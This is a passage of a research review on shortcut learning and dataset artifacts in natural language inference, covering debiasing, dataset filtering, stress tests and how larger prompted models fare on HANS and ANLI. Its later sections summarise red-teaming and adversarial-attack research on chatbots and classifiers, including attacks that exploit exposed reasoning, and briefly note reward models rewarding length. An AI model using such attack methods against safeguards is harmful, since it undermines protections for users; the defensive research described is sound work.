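Six years after the first debiasing papers, the four older methods still gained between 7 and 10 points on HANS, so their success there was not just luck. But HANS had inspired many of these methods, and none of the four gained more than 0.2 points on the related stress tests.

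InterpoLL begins like Just Train Twice, with a small model whose mistakes identify the items that break a shortcut. For each item the small model got right, the main network's internal representation of that item is blended with its representation of a random item that has the same label but that the small model got wrong. The second item contributes at most half of the blend. Blending weakens the shortcut's features while keeping the label correct.

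The method did better on both kinds of test. It also raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data for six language tasks from 69.3% to 72.4%, while the best of three earlier methods reached 69.9%. This is the strongest evidence that debiasing can help beyond the test that exposed the fault. A replication would be useful, though, because another result in the paper is surprising. When the researchers made 5% of the training labels wrong, ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, far more than one would expect from so few errors.

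Korakakis and colleagues also used probes to check how easily they could read the shortcuts from each network's representations. After most of the older repairs, the overlap shortcut was easier to read than after ordinary training. As in the finding about birds and backgrounds, a repair can change how much a network relies on a feature without removing it. Later fine-tuning on other data might make the network rely on the shortcut again.

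InterpoLL still helped the largest model in the study, T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, almost thirty times as many as the smaller BERT. It raised T5-3B's accuracy on HANS from 78.9% to 84.5%, and on the paraphrase test PAWS from 51.2% to 65.1%. But T5-3B without any repair already did better on HANS than the smaller BERT with the best repair. T5 also dates from 2019, and this comparison does not include the much larger prompted models, whose results on HANS raise separate questions about what a high score means.

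None of these papers reports that a company used its method in a product. The methods are also a poor fit for chatbots, which write free text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels.

The closest equivalent in a modern system may be the reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model can learn to give long answers higher scores because people often did, and the chatbot then learns to be wordy. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) cites the 2019 paper by He and colleagues alongside research on this length bias. Some researchers who work on newer systems therefore know of the idea of fitting the shortcut first and learning from what remains, but the citation isn't evidence that any developer trains a reward model this way.

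## Did finding flaws in datasets change how models are tested and trained?

Debiasing changes how a network learns from a flawed dataset, but not the dataset itself. Other researchers worked on the datasets, especially the tests. Much of that work goes back to a simple check of how often a classifier still finds the right answer when part of the input is hidden.

### Guessing without the premise

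A classifier that never receives the premise should do no better at natural language inference (NLI) than always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues had found that a simple classifier of this kind got about two thirds of SNLI right. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets with a neural network. The network scored 69% on SNLI and 55% on MNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores about 35%. It beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets, and on one of those six its 86.6% was higher than the best previously reported result (80.6%).

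The margins were largest on SNLI and MNLI, for which crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. The network showed no improvement on three of the five datasets where people only judged existing pairs.

These cues came from the task workers were given. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 SNLI hypotheses with "Nobody", all of them contradictions, and "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps" were among the ten strongest signs of that label. Almost any activity in a photo conflicts with the person being asleep, so workers who had to contradict a caption could keep reusing that answer, and nothing in the instructions rewarded a less obvious one. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because many photos showed dogs. Neutral sentences needed an extra detail, which made them longer, and half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. Most individual cues are rare ("nobody" occurs in 0.1%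 of contradictions), so banning a few words would not have cleaned the data.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into easy ones, which their classifier got right without the premise, and hard ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, a leading network of the time, scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI items and 71.3% on the hard ones. On MNLI, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. Reporting the two scores separately shows more accurately how well ESIM performs, but doesn't change the model.

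Some of the clues reflected facts about the world rather than mistakes in the dataset. In the dataset where Poliak and colleagues' network did best, it could guess that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" was false. It had learned something about experts and campaigns, as most people would want a language system to do.

### Filtering out the easy questions

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced a method called AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which removes items that are too predictable even if nobody can name the pattern that gives them away. They used it to build a test of common sense out of sentence pairs such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 such questions, and other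 workers approved 53,000 of them. The filtering then had four steps:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discard those. Use the network to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions. Each classifier predicts the answers to the questions outside its sample.
3. Score each question by the share of these predictions that were right, and remove the 500 highest-scoring questions, as long as they score at least 75%.
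4. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions reach that threshold.

AFLite's filtering left 12,282 questions. One question it removed was about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. A network can solve it by matching the positive word "exciting" to the balls, which the monkey loved. Counting words would not have revealed this pattern, because no single word indicates the answer.

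People scored 94.0% on the filtered test. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which AFLite had discarded. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it only on the 9,248 training questions that AFLite kept, it did no better than guessing, but it scored 74.7% after training on about 10,000 questions from the larger set. RoBERTa therefore learned most of what it used on the test from the discarded questions. Either those questions contained useful knowledge as well as artifacts, or the filtered test still contained weaker forms of the same artifacts.

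*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI and kept about a third of the data. The best model's accuracy fell from 92% on the original test set to 62% on the filtered one. The filtering method itself caused much of that fall, since AFLite removes the items easiest to predict from RoBERTa's representations.

Their stronger evidence is about training. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over five runs, on the HANS items where each shortcut gives the wrong answer.

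| SNLI training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 items | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| A random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| The 182,000 that AFLite kept | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Filtering produced a better model here, using a third of the data and without anyone describing the shortcuts. On a separate collection of NLI stress tests, however, training on the filtered data changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. Debiasing methods had also produced large gains on HANS and small ones elsewhere.

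### How the Winograd schemas fell

WinoGrande was a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. Experts wrote the original sentences in pairs, changing a word to reverse the answer, and the test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue outside the changed word would point to the same answer in both sentences, so it would be right only half the time. This design guarded against shortcuts years before the studies of SNLI.

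Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, trace how the challenge failed as a test. No system did much better than chance at a competition in 2016, and systems based on BERT still scored near chance in 2018. In May 2019 a fine-tuned language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November RoBERTa had nearly solved the set, reaching 90.1% after training on WinoGrande, a newer and harder test.

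Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge, now agree with its early critics. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the schemas does not demonstrate common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for the reasons behind the high scores. They gave a model credit only if it got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. RoBERTa's score on the original schemas fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. They then deleted the two candidate answers, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". These fragments have no sensible answer, but RoBERTa still got both sentences right in 40.4% of the pairs. On WinoGrande it scored 31.1%, so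 AFLite had apparently reduced the artifacts without removing them all.

Elazar and colleagues also tested language models that had no training on such questions. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and asked the model to choose between "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. They concluded that the models had learned little common sense from pretraining and that most of the progress came from fine-tuning. This conclusion is too strong for the original schemas, where the best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 57.6% of the pairs right. It still got 54.8% without the sentences that people had marked as solvable by word association. All these models date from 2019 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about later ones.

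### Edited pairs and simple checks

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea of near-identical pairs to ordinary datasets. Experts slightly change items from an existing test, usually so that the correct answer changes too. One dataset has questions about the order of events in sentences such as "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. A model that relies only on the other words in the sentence will give the same answer to both versions.

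The original items and their edits form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on a set if it gets every item right. On the dataset about the order of events, a leading system scored 73.2% on the original items and 63.3% on the edited ones, but it was consistent on only 40.6% of the sets. In all ten datasets, models scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited items. People scored at most 7 points lower on the four datasets where the researchers tested them. Most edits took one to three minutes, so improving a test this way takes little work.

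Gardner and colleagues edited examples without consulting a model, so that the results would not reflect one model's peculiarities. They acknowledged that contrast sets can only reveal failures. A model that passes may still fail on an edit nobody thought of. Training on similar edits had brought no advantage on other NLI datasets, so the same technique can improve testing without improving models.

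*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) moved further from the usual test sets. Its method, CheckList, borrows from software engineering, where programmers test each function of a program separately. For each ability on a list, such as handling negation or names, users write up to three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, and a directional test makes a change that should move the answer in only one direction, if at all.

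They tested three commercial services that detect whether a text is favourable, along with research models, including a RoBERTa model trained for the task on film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 7.2% |
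| Replacing one place name with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Adding an insult makes the text more favourable | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

RoBERTa did badly on other tasks. It was more accurate than people on a standard test of whether two questions mean the same thing, but it never recognised that "Is Nicole related to Heather?" means the same as "Is Heather related to Nicole?"

CheckList also provides unusually direct evidence of use by a company. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's service, which already had its own tests for problems such as negation. The team thought of about 30 new tests and had time to implement about 20. These revealed many unknown faults, which the team planned to fix in the next version. The paper predates those fixes, so it shows that testing improved but not whether the product did. In a separate experiment,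 18 NLP practitioners had two hours to test a model. Those without CheckList found an average of 2.2 significant faults, while those with its list of abilities and test-writing tools found 6.2.

### Tests that people keep rewriting

A fixed test becomes less useful as models improve. ANLI was supposed to avoid this by having people write new items to fool each new model. This process made models harder to fool. In the first round, 18.3% of the workers' attempts fooled the model and passed a check by other people. In the third round, against a stronger model, 8.6% did.

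Nie and colleagues took precautions against artifacts. Some workers wrote only test items, so a model could not benefit from learning their habits, and models did almost as well on those items as on the rest. Yet a version of RoBERTa that received only the hypothesis scored between 43% and 50% on the three rounds, compared with 33% for guessing. With the premise, it scored 73.8% on the first round but only 48.9% and 44.4% on the second and third, barely better than without it. Scores on these harder rounds therefore depended little on whether a model had used the premise.

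ANLI also supplied training data. When Nie and colleagues replaced some ordinary NLI data with the same amount of ANLI data, RoBERTa's accuracy on the first round rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI hardly changed. Adding ANLI also raised RoBERTa's score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. This gain is plausible because workers had often used numbers to fool the models, but Liu, Schwartz and Smith had found a shortcut in that test. Adding ANLI made almost no difference on the tests of negation and word overlap.

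In *Dynabench*, Kiela and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public website where people could try to fool current models on several tasks and researchers could collect the results as new data. This made repeated rounds easier to organise, but it did not show whether items that fool a model are a fair sample of the task.

### Should a good dataset have no easy clues?

Gururangan and colleagues had already doubted that deleting easy items would work. Many of these items are good inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal", and a model trained without them may not learn them. They preferred to balance the data so that a word like "no" would occur equally often with every label.

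In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) went further and argued that in a complex language task every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious. For example, "terrible" often appears in bad reviews, but a review can call a film "not terrible at all", so the word alone should not decide the answer. They showed mathematically that realistic datasets move further from the ideal of having no such correlations as they grow, because of the habits of the people who create them. They also derived a statistical test for artifacts, used it to find subtler biases than earlier work had described, and showed that these biases affected models too.

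Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) replied in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words still leaves combinations of words that more powerful models can exploit. Balancing everything, they argued, would also remove the common sense and world knowledge that a model should learn. They suggested giving models more context, letting them decline to answer, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

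The experiments partly support this reply. The correlation that lets a model guess that a campaign isn't sentient is worth keeping, and RoBERTa learned nothing usable from WinoGrande's filtered training questions. But the argument is mostly about training data. Removing easy clues from a test takes nothing away from a model that has learned about the world elsewhere. The case for balanced training data is even weaker for prompted models, which don't learn the task from one dataset.

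Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting test items that fool current models guarantees low scores but obscures the abilities a test should measure. A test made this way can leave out whatever the models already do well, even if the task requires it. They wanted tests that cover the task properly, have reliable labels, are large enough to detect small improvements, and discourage harmful social bias.

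ANLI's results support part of this. When both models were trained on the same data, RoBERTa scored higher than XLNet on SNLI and MNLI but lower on ANLI's third round (44.4% against 48.3%), which workers had written to fool RoBERTa. Someone who compared the models only on that round would have picked the one that did worse on ordinary NLI data.

### What is still in use

Researchers still hide part of the input to find flawed questions. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a test of questions about images, removed questions that language models could answer without the image. Researchers also still filter out questions that strong models can answer. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert knowledge, the organisers rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. Both practices change how models are tested rather than how they are trained. Bowman and Dahl's objection could also be raised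 against the second, because the exam's questions were selected so that leading models would score low at first.

Researchers now also check data written by language models for artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* reports that classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI. Different language models seem to produce similar artifacts, much as different crowdworkers did, so mixing data from several models may not remove the artifacts.

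*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for flaws in datasets. A language model proposes patterns and writes a small program to check sentences for each one. Statistical tests identify which patterns are associated with a label. Another language model then edits the pattern out of some items without changing their meaning. If a classifier becomes less confident in the associated label, it was relying on the pattern. This step distinguishes patterns that are only in the data from those the model uses. On MNLI, BERT relied on 9 of 10 patterns and RoBERTa on 6. Retraining the last layer on data balanced by these patterns raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. Ravuru and Srivastava also found suspicious patterns in RewardBench2, a test of the reward models that score chatbots' answers, but did not use these patterns to repair a reward model.

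The repairs that target the old NLI artifacts look less useful. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again found "nobody", "no" and "never" among the strongest cues for contradiction in SNLI. Removing its debiasing method lowered the model's SNLI score by 0.2 percentage points.

Adversarial data has had its clearest use in safety. For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Emily Dinan and others had people write offensive messages that a classifier would miss. They retrained the classifier on the messages that got past it, then repeated the process. The participants used less profanity, which existing classifiers could already catch, and more figurative language, negation and knowledge of the world. The retrained classifiers were harder to fool. The researchers left open whether the same process could make text-generating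 models safe.

Developers now routinely pay people to attack chatbots before release, a practice called red teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, described classifiers that screen what users send to a chatbot and what it writes back. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break an early version. Language models wrote most of the training data, which included harmful and harmless examples, some disguised in the style of known attacks. Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

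The resemblance to the 2019 loop is close, but it doesn't prove that one led to the other, since computer security has long relied on hired attackers. The main problem with adversarial tests is that an NLI test should represent ordinary language, and people trying to fool a model don't write that way. This problem doesn't arise for a safety classifier, because it has to withstand people who are trying to fool it, which makes their attacks the right data.

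## Did scale remove the old weaknesses or only the old test failures?

Newer models pass many of the tests that older ones failed, usually without anyone having tried to fix the specific weakness. The weakness may be gone, but the model may instead have trained on enough similar cases to pass, or the test may never have required the ability it was supposed to measure.

### Learning from a few hundred exceptions

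The first big improvement on HANS came with pretraining. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examined the source of that improvement by fine-tuning several models on MNLI and testing them on HANS. A copy of BERT with no pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. The smaller pretrained BERT scored 62.5% and the larger one 71.4%. The larger RoBERTa, pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

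Tu and colleagues found that pretraining had not taught these models enough about language to reject false inferences regardless of the fine-tuning data. MNLI's training set has 727 items that break the word overlap rule, because the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. McCoy and colleagues, evidently counting differently, had found 261. Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailed items by overlap and removed them, starting with those that had the most. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of items at random did no harm.

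Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning from rare exceptions, but it helped little when there were none. The exceptions also took longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off will therefore miss the later gains on HANS.

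On PAWS, the paraphrase test, pretraining hardly helped. BERT without pretraining scored 40.6%, and the larger RoBERTa scored 39.5%. The training data, pairs of questions from the website Quora, contained 247 exceptions to the rule that sentences with the same words mean the same thing. These exceptions were harder to learn from because PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and often differ only in subtle grammar. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 items from each test, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS.

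If this explanation is right, training on more varied data should remove shortcuts whose exceptions are common and easy to learn, but leave the others. HANS was an easy test for later models to pass because its sentences are short and built from a few templates.

### HANS without fine-tuning

Large language models that answer from a prompt don't learn the task from MNLI, so we might expect them to avoid its overlap rule. Yuan and colleagues tested eight of them on HANS. The table gives two models' accuracy on the items where each rule is wrong. The solved examples in the prompts came from MNLI.

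| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 99.3% | 71.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4, no examples, step by step | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no examples | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three examples | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no examples, step by step | 69.7% | 44.7% | 25.3% |

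GPT-4 no longer accepted false inferences in which the hypothesis merely rearranged the premise's words. It still accepted about a quarter of those in which the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise.

LLaMA2-Chat-70B, an open model from Meta, accepted nearly every false inference once its prompt included solved examples. It still got 57.8% of ordinary MNLI items right, so it was not simply answering "entailment" to everything. ChatGLM3-6B scored 0% on all three columns, but it also got only 35.6% on MNLI, so it was probably giving the same answer almost every time, and its zeros are weak evidence about overlap.

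Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their LLaMA2 results are too inconsistent to support a general claim. With examples in the prompt, the three LLaMA2 models did steadily worse as size increased. Without examples, the largest did best on two of the three rules.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested ten models on HANS with eight MNLI examples in the prompt. GPT-4 got 64% of the non-entailed items right, compared with an average of 87.5% with the three-example prompt in the table. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 68%, compared with about 3% for the chat version in the table. This study and the one in the table used different prompts and different versions of the models, so a HANS score describes a model together with its prompt. Size didn't explain the differences between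 models either. Three GPT models that Mueller and colleagues believed to be equally large scored 82%, 91% and 70%.

The studies also disagree about step-by-step reasoning. Yuan and colleagues found that it reduced the use of shortcuts, but Mueller and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on non-entailed items for eight of the ten models. One early version of GPT-3 fell from 82% to 2%. Mueller and colleagues had included written-out reasoning in their examples, whereas the prompts in the table only asked for it. Even in the table, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 better on one rule and worse on another. None of these models had received the later kind of training that makes a model reason at length, so we can't infer much from either result about models that have.

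By 2025, overall scores on HANS had improved a lot. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI with no examples in the prompt, while a fine-tuned BERT averaged 52% on HANS. Adding an Abstract Meaning Representation of each sentence to the prompt, a text diagram of who did what to whom, raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87%, which would have looked like progress on its own, but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between similar sentences, so the model rejected more inferences, including correct ones.

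### What is left to gain on MNLI and ANLI

*Lost in Inference* tested six base models, which are pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. The largest was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Even with solved examples in the prompt, none scored above 70% on the third round of ANLI, where workers had tried to fool RoBERTa. Size clearly helped, since the three Llama models had trained on the same amount of text and the larger ones did better on nearly every test.

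On MNLI, by contrast, a higher score might not mean a better model. The researchers read 40 items that the largest Llama had supposedly got wrong and found all of them open to interpretation. On one item, 31 of the 100 people who labelled it agreed with the model.

The researchers also checked whether the test items had leaked into the pretraining data. They trained two models themselves, so they could search the data for overlapping text. They found almost none for HANS. They found some for MNLI, probably because its premises come from public sources, but it did not raise the scores.

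Newer models have done better on ANLI. In November 2026, the open model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 75.2% across the benchmark's three rounds, and Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, averaged 77.9%. These averages include the easier early rounds, so they can't be compared directly with the 70% score on the third round.

### Removing the nouns

Both scores come from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which studies what models do when half the information is missing. People often can't label an NLI item once all its nouns are removed, but in 2021 and 2022 Talman and others found that fine-tuned encoders such as BERT still labelled most MNLI items correctly without them. The new study repeated the experiment with eight large language models and compared two explanations. A model might recognise a damaged item because it had trained on the original, or it might rely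 on remaining cues, such as a "not" in the hypothesis, which in MNLI often goes with the contradiction label.

A model that guesses among three labels gets a third of the items right, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much of its performance above chance a model retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the accuracy on intact items, s_pert the accuracy on damaged ones, and c the accuracy from guessing. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8% on intact items, which is 54.5 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Without nouns its R was 72, so it kept 72% of those 54.5 points, or about 39.2. Adding back the 33.3 gives an accuracy of about 72.5%. (The measured figure was 72.8%, and the difference comes from rounding R.)

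Missing words also push many models towards a single answer. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 96% of the MNLI items without nouns. Where the researchers had a model's numerical score for each label, they corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all items before picking the label with the highest result. Without the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would seem to retain 22% on MNLI instead of 49%.

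The table gives the percentage that some of the systems retained without nouns.

| System | MNLI | ANLI | New items in MNLI's style | New items without known cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
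| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

Every system that answered directly kept a far larger share of its performance on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Size made little difference to this share. Of the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, the larger was 10 points more accurate on intact ANLI items, but both kept similar shares of their performance.

Memorisation does not explain the gap. The researchers searched a public collection of OLMo training text and found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's. If seeing the text in training made models robust, they should have found ANLI easier than MNLI without nouns. Models were also no more robust on items whose premises were in the collection.

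The evidence for shortcuts is stronger, though less uniform. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis labelled 54.3% of MNLI items correctly. When the researchers removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on those items than on the others. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", it lost more on those items than on the others. The smaller OLMo and Qwen followed the same pattern, but without the nouns, GPT-4o lost more on the items the classifier had labelled correctly.

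The researchers therefore built 368 new items that no model could have trained on, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote most of the hypotheses. They wrote 168 in MNLI's style, following its original instructions and examples, and 148 under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Each of the other 52 items paired an earlier version of a Wikipedia sentence with a later one. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only the items for which every label matched the intended one.

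Without nouns, all eight models retained more on the items in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, the order reversed in all seven models tested. The result is hard to explain by memorisation, but it has weaknesses, because most items had only one annotator and the cue-free hypotheses were also longer. Models retained a good deal even on the cue-free items, so they probably relied partly on something other than the cues the researchers had removed.

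Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This could mean reasoning makes a model less dependent on MNLI's cues, but Grok answered only 400 items per task and the researchers could not correct its preference for particular labels. On the new items, it followed the same pattern as the other models. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether they would follow it too.

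### Able to draw the inference, and still using the cue

When no words were missing, all eight models labelled between 93% and 98% of the cue-free items correctly, so they could evidently draw the inference without the known cues. This is compatible with the other results, because training rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it. If a hypothesis contains "never" and contradicts its premise, the cue and the meaning lead to the same label, and a model can learn to use both. On an intact item, nobody can tell which one produced the answer. Removing the nouns removes most of the meaning but leaves the cue.

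For the same reason, removing nouns can't show how much the cue matters when the sentence is complete. A person who had to label two sentences with missing words might also rely on the word "never", and would still read an ordinary sentence properly. Similarly, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested twelve reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with only the choices shown. Their written reasoning often recalled facts or eliminated options, so a correct answer did not have to come from a shallow cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the same with yes/no questions about biomedicine. Models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages that contained the evidence, probably because they already knew the answers.

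A better test is to make the cue point to the wrong answer in a complete sentence. Yuan and colleagues did so by adding a true statement with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to ordinary MNLI hypotheses. The right label stays the same, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. It reached 67.3% when the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning. Some of the loss probably comes from the odd phrasing, because repeating a phrase like "and red is red" five times in the premise lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 67.4% even without a negation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures describe an old model, but they show that a model can do very well on rearranged sentences and still make mistakes when an irrelevant negation is added.

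### Grammar as a clue to the topic

Models can also learn shortcuts from data unrelated to NLI. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied grammatical patterns (sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb). If most of the geography questions in a model's training data share one pattern, the model may treat that pattern as a sign that the answer is a country. In their example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same pattern.

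Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements that linked pairs such as a city and its country. Each kind of link had its own grammatical pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the pairs correctly in the familiar pattern, but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. The smallest model scored 93% and 42%. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time in the familiar pattern. Instruction-tuned models were no less prone to these errors.

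The researchers deliberately made the patterns perfect clues, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is in real training data. But the result fits the earlier finding about BERT and RoBERTa that a model has little protection without exceptions to learn from, even if it is thirteen times as large.

Shaib and colleagues have weaker evidence about existing commercial models. They replaced some words in the instructions with synonyms and asked GPT-4o to classify the sentiment of tweets. It was correct 69% of the time when the instructions followed familiar patterns and 36% when they followed other patterns. The researchers call this result speculative because they don't know whether GPT-4o trained on the dataset. They counted an instruction as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. An instruction that failed before is likely to fail again with a synonym or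 two, so part of the gap comes from how they sorted the instructions.

### Size, reasoning and deliberate attacks

Unlike a fixed test such as HANS, an attacker can adapt to the model and keep trying inputs until one makes it fail. Increasing model size has improved adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand such attacks, less than it has improved ordinary accuracy.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models ranging from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters by adding short strings of text meant to cause mistakes. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, one model was easier to fool than another a fiftieth of its size. Larger models learned more from each example in adversarial training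 and often withstood a new kind of attack better afterwards. But in the sizes tested, when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker still gained on the defender, though by less as the models grew.

Later results on size are mixed too. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a reward model, and the middle one was generally the hardest to fool. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models that learned a task from examples in a prompt, some of which had the wrong label. Models with more capacity tolerated more wrong labels, with some exceptions. But models that did badly even with correct labels had almost no tolerance for wrong ones, so much of the trend may reflect whether a model could do the task at all.

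Reasoning for longer has helped more consistently, within limits. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. When the rules were unambiguous, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as the models used more computation for reasoning, even without training against those attacks. Attackers could often still find a loophole if the rules were ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues say that larger-scale pretraining, by contrast, had brought limited gains, if any.

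*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in smaller open models. But it also showed that more compute makes the models less robust if an attacker can access the intermediate reasoning, because each extra step gives the attacker another target.

General progress improved results on HANS more than most repairs did, but against deliberate attacks, direct work on the problem has helped more. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that draws on a public competition to attack chatbots, reports that more capable models were only slightly more robust. The large improvements came from companies that worked on robustness directly, for example by adding separate classifiers to flag harmful exchanges, though all the models remained vulnerable.

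### Gone, reduced, hidden and persistent weaknesses

Strong models no longer follow the simplest form of the overlap rule. GPT-4 rejected all the false inferences that only rearranged the premise's words, and a version of GPT-3 had already rejected 96.9% of them in 2022. The 2019 distractors that only shared words with the question also no longer worked on the newer models tested in 2024.

Other weaknesses have shrunk. GPT-4 still made mistakes when a hypothesis copied a phrase or clause from its premise, but far fewer than BERT. Models have also become less sensitive to changes in form. In *FLUKE*, the effect of rewording maths problems between active and passive voice fell from 11 on the smallest Llama 3.1 to 2 on the middle one, then rose to 6 on the largest, on a scale where lower is better. Convincing distractors and deliberate attacks still succeed, though less often against the best-defended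 models.

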